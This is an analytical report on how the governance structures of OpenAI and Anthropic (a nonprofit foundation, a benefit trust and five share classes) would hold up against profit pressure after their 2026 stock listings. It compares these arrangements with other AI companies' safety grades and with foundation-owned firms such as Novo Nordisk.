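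New shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's protection against investors, who need two-thirds of all the shares to remove a director of OpenAI PBC. If the Foundation now owns 22.3% and votes against a removal, the others need about 86% of the remaining shares. If the listing then adds new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's holding falls to about 20%, and the others need about 83% of the rest. That would still be very hard to reach, especially with thousands of small investors who may never vote. The bigger danger is that the Foundation's directors, most of whom also run OpenAI PBC, might agree to give up some of their powers to make the shares easier to sell.

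EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes Bracy and more than 50 organizations, has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI disclose all of its governance risks and what they could cost investors. Bracy argues that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. She says OpenAI would be the first charity of its legal type to take public a business it controls. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before it lists, amid concern over Altman's outside investments.

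People who want strong nonprofit control could help the Foundation by clearly warning investors about it, because stockholders who knew that a committee could halt a profitable model would have less reason to feel cheated when it did. The warnings in OpenAI's purple boxes served the same purpose in 2019. A listing would also force some disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the American public generally have to file their important contracts and describe directors' conflicts of interest, so investors might learn more about the committee's powers from the prospectus than the public has learned from the restructuring agreements in a year.

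The SEC can require OpenAI to describe its structure, but it cannot require the Foundation to exercise the control that structure provides. Halting a model in the months before a listing would lower the price that new investors were willing to pay, and with it the value of the Foundation's own shares. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November 2026, and its quarterly performance was already running nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to a summary that accompanied EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

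## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's trust, from its design to the stock market

Anthropic went public in November 2026, before OpenAI, after warning investors that their votes would generally change nothing. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of its seven directors, and its seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. Anthropic added the founders' control late. It had designed the Trust to share power with investors, who could end the Trust if enough of them agreed.

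### Why Anthropic wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). The company's legal advisers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the founders believed it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They therefore needed investors from the start. The PBC form let the company's directors consider harm to outsiders.

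When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained why it thought that permitting directors to consider the public's interests was not enough. A director who gave great weight to the public would still answer to investors, and would often receive shares as pay. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with the company directly and can demand better terms, but the general public has no contract to renegotiate. Anthropic therefore expected ordinary governance to work worst for technologies with the largest externalities, and it thought AI's externalities might be larger than those of any earlier technology.

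Anthropic changed who elects its directors because it thought laws had not caught up with AI. Strong AI laws would weaken that reason.

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents included an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The Committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for suitable people and have lawyers search the design for weaknesses.

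Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and not just to reach the market first. This boundary is as unclear as the one around safety and security decisions at OpenAI PBC. Setting a release date is ordinary commercial strategy unless the model is known to be dangerous, and the company's own employees are the people most likely to discover that it is.

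### How the trustees get and use their power

The Trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as Anthropic. It holds the company's Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. In 2023 they could elect one of the five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It increased their power gradually because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought that young companies often work best with few people to consult.

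Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, the AI safety specialist who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trustees have since chosen their colleagues by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. No one outside the Trust, including investors, can vote a trustee out, even if the trustees grow too comfortable with the company.

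The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, and give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The trustees' power over the company therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees.

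Anthropic's 2023 announcement gives no figure for the trustees' pay. Even without shares, a trustee who receives a large fee might want to stay on good terms with the company.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The right to ask is most useful to trustees who already know what to ask for.

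Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The right to notice does not itself let the trustees stop a plan, so they would normally have to work through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, however, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions.

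The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the Trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on agreements with the directors protected investors. Without it, trustees could have elected a friendly board and then agreed with it to expand their own powers. The supermajority was a "failsafe" against trustees who used their powers badly, and Anthropic made the required majority grow as the trustees' power grew. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported Fried and Reiter's finding that investors could also use this rule to remove the directors the Trust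 had elected.

### Late appointments and an unpublished agreement

The trustees were slow to fill the seats they controlled. The 2021 committee was supposed to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, did not join the board until 2024. Since February 2026 the trustees have had the right to elect four of seven directors. They appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April, which seems to have given their directors a majority for the first time. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7, so the majority appears to have lasted only a few weeks.

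The empty seat affected who controlled the board because it left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest.

Anthropic's 2023 argument for a gradual transfer of power answers part of this criticism. The company also gave the trustees their majority of seats a year before its own deadline. But the argument does not explain why the trustees left a seat empty for months after they gained the right to fill it.

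loops also criticized Anthropic for keeping the trust agreement private, along with a voting agreement that might commit the trustees to electing directors in certain ways. The public charter allowed the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent. The rule that let stockholders override the trustees therefore had to be somewhere else, and loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint about undisclosed terms on October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

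Anthropic's lawyers had published a summary of the main terms in 2023, and the company disclosed more in the prospectus, including how trustees choose fellow trustees. It declined to comment when Reuters reported on the filing. A summary is enough to understand the design, but a dispute between trustees and stockholders would depend heavily on the exact terms, such as the size of a supermajority or how long investors must have held their shares.

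By October the Trust also had almost entirely new members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the original five trustees left. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the others as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs joined days before the filing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom Anthropic had introduced as a trustee when two founding trustees left, was no longer on the list.

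In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members' careers support this view. Bernanke knows a lot about running an independent institution under pressure, which is useful for choosing directors. But since Christiano left, the trustees have had no comparable specialist to tell them whether a worrying test result is serious, so they depend more on the company's own researchers.

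### Five classes of stock

The structure became more complicated with the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
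| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general votes | None |

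Stockholders use the general vote for most of their decisions, including electing every director the trustees do not choose. The founders hold a majority of that vote through their Class F shares alone, and their Class A shares give them additional votes.

Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives a total of about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, based on an amended prospectus. The founders thus own about 13% of the company but control its general vote, much as Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta with 13.6%. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock.

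Zuckerberg's votes come from shares he owns, so he would lose votes if he gave enough of them away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3% of the company between them, but they would keep 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing new shares does not dilute their majority either. This makes it easier for them to give their equity away, and owning less will give them less to gain personally from a reckless release. But their power will eventually have almost nothing to do with how much of the company they own, and investors who think the founders are running it badly cannot buy enough shares to outvote them.

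Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record partly supports this, since they accepted a trust that can outvote them on the board. But this defense relies on seven particular people, and the Trust was supposed to make the company's safety depend less on who ran it.

### The seven directors

loops listed the directors as they stood in early October. The listing replaced separate elections by common and preferred stockholders with a single general vote.

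| Director in October 2026 | Who elected the seat before the listing | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Yasmin Razavi, venture capitalist | Preferred stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
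| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May | The Trust | The Trust |

Investors lost the most from this change. Anthropic created a board seat for them in 2023 so that the board would always hear their views directly, but the founders can now decide who fills it.

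Zinner notes that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the Trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

### When founders and employees can overrule the trustees

The founders' share does not let them remove the directors chosen by the trustees, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as carrying votes on specified protections.

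The founders therefore need the employees' agreement. Without this requirement, they could end the Trust whenever it became inconvenient. In his list of main points, Mowshowitz does not say what majority of employees is needed, or whether the two groups could reverse a single decision or only change the Trust's powers. The lawyers' 2023 account describes only changes to the Trust and its rights, which suggests that the override can rewrite the rules but not reverse individual board votes.

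Even a high threshold might not protect the trustees for long. If Anthropic's employees were as united as the 97% at OpenAI who turned on their board in 2023, and each had an equal vote, they would meet a two-thirds or even nine-tenths requirement. Anthropic has in effect given its staff a legal way to revolt. One advantage is that a formal vote is slower than a mass threat to resign, so the trustees would have time to explain themselves.

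Employees could also save the Trust by refusing to help the founders end it. Many own shares, which gives them a reason to side with the founders, but some joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

Outside investors seem to have lost their veto. The 2023 supermajority requirement protected investors. Since the listing, all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so no majority of that vote can form against the founders' wishes. Fried and Reiter, who preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of the veto, would have much less reason to prefer it now.

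### What happens as the founders leave

Seven people own the company that holds the Class F share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes.

With seven founders, a majority is four. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general vote, and those two might be the Amodeis, who are brother and sister. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

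The Class A stockholders would then control the general vote and could elect the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. They could not elect all three at once, because the board would split into three groups, each elected at a different time for a three-year term. Companies once used staggered terms mainly to resist hostile takeovers. Class T stock has no expiry date, so the trustees would continue to elect a majority. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

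That would bring the company closer to the 2023 design, with trustees and investors sharing the board. But if several founders left together over a disagreement about safety, the trustees would suddenly become the main check on the company while the staff was in turmoil.

Anthropic has also planned for losing the Trust. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose directors who weighed profit heavily.

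### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, but disagree about how likely this is. The model would earn billions of dollars. The trustees want to hold it back for six months, while Dario Amodei wants to release it next week.

1. The trustees can ask for the test results and tell the directors and Amodei what they think. They cannot order a delay. Anthropic states in the prospectus that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

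2. Amodei can go ahead unless the board stops him. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to leave such a decision to the board. A director therefore has to raise the matter before next week. Narasimhan and Liddell are well placed to do it, because they make up the board's safety and risk committee.

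3. The board votes. If every seat is full and all four of the trustees' directors want to wait, they win by four to three. One defection gives Amodei the victory. With an empty seat the vote could be three to three, and if the listed company has kept the old tie-breaking rule, Amodei wins again.

4. The trustees can replace a director who voted for the release and ask the board to vote a second time. The additional approval for one seat might delay them. By then customers may have had the model for weeks. Anthropic could withdraw it from its own servers, but not undo what people had already learned from it.

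5. If the board orders a delay and Amodei ignores it, the directors can dismiss him as chief executive. He would probably remain a director, since the founders control the vote for his seat.

6. The founders can ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. If enough employees agree, the founders can change the rules under which the trustees' directors hold their majority.

The trustees are strongest in the middle of this sequence. At the beginning they may not learn about the model in time, and at the end they face what defeated OpenAI's board: a popular chief executive and worried staff who own shares. They could improve their chances by filling every seat with reliable directors and getting the company to agree before any dispute that certain models need the board's approval.

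The directors chosen by the trustees would also have less legal support than OpenAI PBC's directors, who, on questions of safety and security, may consider only the mission. Anthropic's directors have only the usual balancing duty, so one who voted to release the model could cite the billions it would earn as a reason.

Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with $2 million of its stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, could sue over that duty. But a lawsuit could not stop a release planned for next week, and a court would probably defer to the directors.

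The arrangement works much better when Amodei himself wants to wait. Investors could not outvote the founders or replace the directors the trustees chose, so he could give up the revenue without much fear for his job. The arrangement is less certain to restrain a founder who is not cautious.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's warnings to investors were less dramatic than OpenAI's had been in 2019. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic described its directors' balancing duty and warned that Class A stockholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Further on, it mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

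Mowshowitz thought the warnings were too mild. In his reading, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission but "sound as much as possible like a normal company", so it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies usually have good legal reasons to overstate risks in a prospectus, because investors can sue if one is left out. If Mowshowitz is right, stockholders will have more reason to feel misled the first time the board gives up a large profit.

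He also found that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but thought the other measures in the "Pacing the Frontier" plan would be useful only if the whole industry adopted them. He wrote that its main business plan was to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The trustees would have a hard time restraining that work because it happens gradually inside the company, so there may be no single release decision for the board to vote on.

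Investors were still willing to pay more than the expected $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that the shares closed that day at $97 and calls the offering the largest ever on the stock market. A day later the shares were down to $88.91.

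Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the underwriters had exercised their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the offering to 1.127 billion shares. It raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling stockholders, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026). A private sale raised another $26 billion. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion in total.

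Reports of the company's value differ. ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Bot Mutiny's share counts give about $1.1 trillion, or $1.3 trillion including options and shares promised to employees.

Seven companies bought shares in the private sale: Microsoft, Google, TSMC Partners and the chipmakers AMD, Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom. Anthropic was already getting chips or computing capacity from five of the seven, directly or through partners. The buyers received Class N shares, which have no general vote. Amazon, with 14.6% of the company, and Google, with 13.4%, hold Class N shares too. This prevents the suppliers from using their shares to press for profit, but they have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that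 any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The money could also protect the board's independence. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, so Anthropic may now have close to $250 billion. About $71 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year from October 2026. A six-month delay to one model would hurt the company but not bankrupt it.

The longer commitments are more worrying. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports total computing commitments of $895.4 billion and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, covering the computing commitments alone would take about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only by growing very quickly, which will probably mean releasing better models on time. The trustees' directors could refuse one release fairly easily, but refusing several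 would threaten contracts that the company signed expecting to keep growing.

Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of five trustees. He and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it clashes badly with profit in a 2026 podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Tallarita's earlier warning about employees still applies, since no class of stock can keep Anthropic's researchers from leaving.

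## Evidence from other AI companies and from older firms controlled by foundations or boards with a mission

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, published law professor Maroussia Lévesque's comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen its trustees try to stop a profitable model, so comparing companies is one of the few ways to judge whether a company's structure changes how it behaves.

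### Three structures, similar choices

Lévesque compares the three companies with one another and OpenAI with its own past. If structure mattered a great deal, the three should act differently when mission and profit conflict, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed when its structure did. She concludes that all three favor their financial interests in the end. In *Coming Soon*, an abstract published two weeks before the full text, Lévesque (2026) blames this on financial pressure and expects stock market listings to increase that pressure.

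Some recent decisions fit her conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from outside experts, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what they do. All four companies also used to ban military uses of their models and now seek defense work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the weaker pledges as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

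A company with a trust, a company under nonprofit control and two ordinary companies all retreated from the same kind of promise. But this doesn't prove that money was the reason. A trustee who owns no shares could believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. Competition would then explain the retreat without any pressure from investors, and changing one company's structure would not have prevented it.

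Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with Lévesque's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. At Google, by contrast, Alex Turner resigned after trying to stop the company from allowing almost any military use. Anthropic gave up revenue for a principle, but losing one contract is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model, and the refusal may have won it some customers and recruits.

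Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* connects the dispute to corporate structure, but the timing makes that connection doubtful. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees seem to have gained a board majority only in April, two months after the refusal. Dario Amodei and his fellow founders probably deserve most of the credit for the refusal. The PBC form let them cite the public interest as their reason, but the board of an ordinary company could have defended the same decision as good for the company's reputation.

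The refusal also had limits. The Index's experts criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on a school that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's model, but maintained that the use had stayed within Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. A board can't reliably enforce limits on a customer's conduct if the company doesn't know what the customer is doing.

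The companies' lobbying does not track their structure either. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. The Index's reviewers found Anthropic's approach to safety regulation generally positive, and OpenAI's and Google's more hostile. On this issue OpenAI, which is under nonprofit control, behaved more like Google, an ordinary company, than like Anthropic, which has a trust.

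Lévesque looks to shareholder activism and securities law to hold companies to their missions. A listed company that tells investors its mission comes first, and then ignores it, may have misled them. Stockholders might then have a legal claim, and campaigners could buy a few shares and challenge the company in public.

These methods are more likely to expose a company than to stop it. Investors who sue over a misleading statement generally have to show that it cost them money, so harm to the public doesn't count unless the share price falls too. At Anthropic, activists cannot outvote the founders. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less. OpenAI did this once California could fine it for breaking its own safety framework, by publishing a second, weaker set of safety rules.

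### Safety grades by company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies several times. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven experts. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The table also gives the 2026 grades for governance and for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy, on a scale from 0 to 10.

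| Company | Structure in July 2026 | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | 1.76 | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | For-profit company | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
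| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | For-profit company | Not graded | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have special structures, average 2.47 for governance, while the other seven companies average 0.93. The experts were partly grading structure itself, since one of the four governance indicators is whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's trust therefore helps its score even if the trustees never act.

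A rough correction, leaving out governance and averaging the other five letter grades, gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. The order stays the same, so it does not depend only on the governance grade. Anthropic's lead over Google shrinks from 0.6 to a little under 0.5 when both averages use the published letters, and OpenAI's lead over Google is only about 0.1.

The differences among ordinary companies are much larger. Google DeepMind scores 2.01 and Mistral, a French company, scores 0.33. The presence of a trust or a charity doesn't explain that gap. Money and the law probably both matter. Google can afford large safety teams, and the institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation because companies in China rely more on the state's rules and publish fewer commitments of their own.

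Google's whistleblowing policy also scored slightly higher than OpenAI's, although Google doesn't publish it and disclosed details only in the institute's survey. These policies matter because employees are often the first to see a problem. But reviewers found that both companies' records fell short of their policies, citing complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and the alleged firing of an OpenAI employee, Ryan Beiermeister.

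OpenAI restructured between the two editions, and its score rose from 2.10 to 2.28. This is only weak evidence that restructuring did no harm, because the indicators changed and the scores of Google and Meta rose by more. The institute collected its evidence by June 3, 2026, so the scores also don't reflect OpenAI's failure to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A more basic weakness is that the Index relies on what companies disclose. The institute cannot verify their claims, and it acknowledges that poor transparency can be hard to tell from poor safety work. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A careful company could therefore score worse than a careless one that discloses more.

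*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies' written safety rules commit them to. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

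The biggest gap between the median and the best practice was in governance. Most of the companies scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. An AI company could appoint a risk officer and auditors now without adopting a special structure. Banks and airlines have both, and their stockholders elect the board in the usual way. Stelling and colleagues graded only whether the commitments existed, so a company with a high score may not be keeping them.

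### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

Anthropic leads both sets of grades. Supporters of its trust would predict this, but so would anyone who knew who founded the company. People who worry about AI are more likely to design an unusual structure, write detailed safety rules and attract staff who care about both. The trust could be a result of that culture without adding much to it.

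Chance is hard to rule out too. If structure had no effect and the five American companies in the Index finished in random order, the two with special structures would still take the top two places one time in ten. Adding the other four companies lowers this to one in 36, but it also means comparing Anthropic with companies in China and France that face different laws, customers and investors.

In a post for ECGI, a network of corporate governance scholars, the legal researcher Weiss (2026) similarly argues that two firms are too few to support reliable general conclusions, even if everything about them were public. Weiss therefore examines the theory behind their governance structures, and is skeptical of it because outsiders who care about the mission often lack the expertise or leverage to stand up to founders and investors. The OpenAI board of 2023 lacked leverage, and Anthropic's current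 trustees may lack technical expertise.

Waiting for more examples may not help much. Idris reports in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* that only four of 96 American AI startups had built social interests into their structures. Most chose traditional forms that appeal to investors.

Companies that change their structure while keeping the same leaders would be more informative. OpenAI did this in 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI did it a year earlier without telling the public.

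### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind failed to win independence from Google in 2021 and now works inside a listed company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through special shares, so they have much the same power as the founders of Meta and Anthropic. This further limits the comparison, because Google and Meta are evidence of how founder-controlled companies behave, but not of what a company would do if ordinary stockholders could replace its leaders.

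The Index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They also criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can in principle correct such a decision, while Google has no known equivalent. Despite this structural difference, the two companies received similar grades for their safety frameworks, C+ for OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind.

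Meta shows that an ordinary company can improve without changing its structure. It rose from sixth to fourth place between the winter and summer editions of the Index, after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more tests. Reviewers noticed that the company's attitude toward the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. But Meta's framework still gives its board no power over releases, so another reshuffle could undo the improvement.

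Meta also has the worst recent record of the large American companies on some ordinary harms. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company. In the verdict, outside law made an ordinary company pay for an externality, but only after the harm had happened.

Musk's xAI had the shortest experiment with a special structure. It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit corporation, and in April became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describe the structures of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as responses to worries about AI safety.

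In May 2024, after about 13 months as a benefit corporation, xAI amended its charter again and gave up that status. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI still described itself in court as a "Nevada benefit corporation" from November 2024, when it joined the lawsuit against OpenAI, until at least May 2025. The change became public only later.

A benefit corporation's mission is weak protection when the people it is supposed to restrain can remove it without having to tell anyone else. xAI, a benefit corporation that had never been a charity, dropped its public purpose so quietly that outsiders took more than a year to notice. OpenAI, by contrast, spent most of a year negotiating its restructuring with two attorneys general, who had a charity's assets to protect.

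It is much less clear that giving up the status changed how xAI behaved. In July 2025, 14 months later, xAI still scored higher than Meta. It kept fourth place in the winter edition, according to Fortune (2025). Its score fell sharply, to 0.65, in the first edition after February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, confirmed that it had bought xAI at a valuation of roughly $250 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the company's new name as SpaceXAI.

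The takeover may not have caused the decline. xAI did not answer the institute's survey this time, and reviewers criticized it over reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images of minors. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk led the company before and after both changes of legal form, and his priorities probably mattered more than either change.

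Some people with direct experience of OpenAI's structure chose not to copy it. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, later founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, also started a company. Gioino, citing the paper by Fried and Reiter, reports that neither company gave mission guardians the power to overrule investors. Sutskever put safety in his company's name but did not think it needed OpenAI's kind of structure. He may have concluded that mission guardians lose important disputes. He may also have trusted himself more than a board, or found that investors trusted him more.

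### Companies that foundations control

Older industries provide many more years of evidence. Bloomberg Government compares the OpenAI Foundation with the European foundations that control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and the furniture company IKEA. In this model, the company competes for customers like any other, while the foundation pursues charitable goals and may receive part of the profits.

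These companies are good evidence against Lori Will's worry about unaccountable boards. They did fairly well in the European research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter, so a business can apparently manage without investors in control. A foundation that never has to sell can also ignore takeover bids, which removes one cause of amoral drift.

But good financial results do not show that a foundation protects outsiders. A foundation that funds charity from a brewer's profits wants the brewer to sell beer. It may be more patient than a venture fund, accepting ten years of lower profits for a stronger business afterwards, but both want the business to succeed. The foundation's mission mostly concerns how it spends the money, whereas OpenAI's mission concerns how the company makes its product, and may sometimes require it not to sell one.

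Judging these companies by profits or survival could even make a safety failure look like a success. Suppose one foundation lets its AI company release a risky model, nothing goes wrong, and profits rise, while another holds its AI company's model back for a year and the company loses half its customers. The first company would look better managed on every financial measure, even if the risk it took was indefensible.

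The OpenAI Foundation would move closer to the European model if it became mainly a grantmaker, which is the role its chairman sees for it. Its directors would then have strong reasons to keep the company growing, and its experience would provide little evidence about whether a foundation can restrain a dangerous business.

Drug companies also need regulators' approval before they sell a new medicine, so the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk does not have to be the main safeguard against a dangerous drug. At OpenAI, a committee of part-time directors may be deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, with no regulator having to approve it first.

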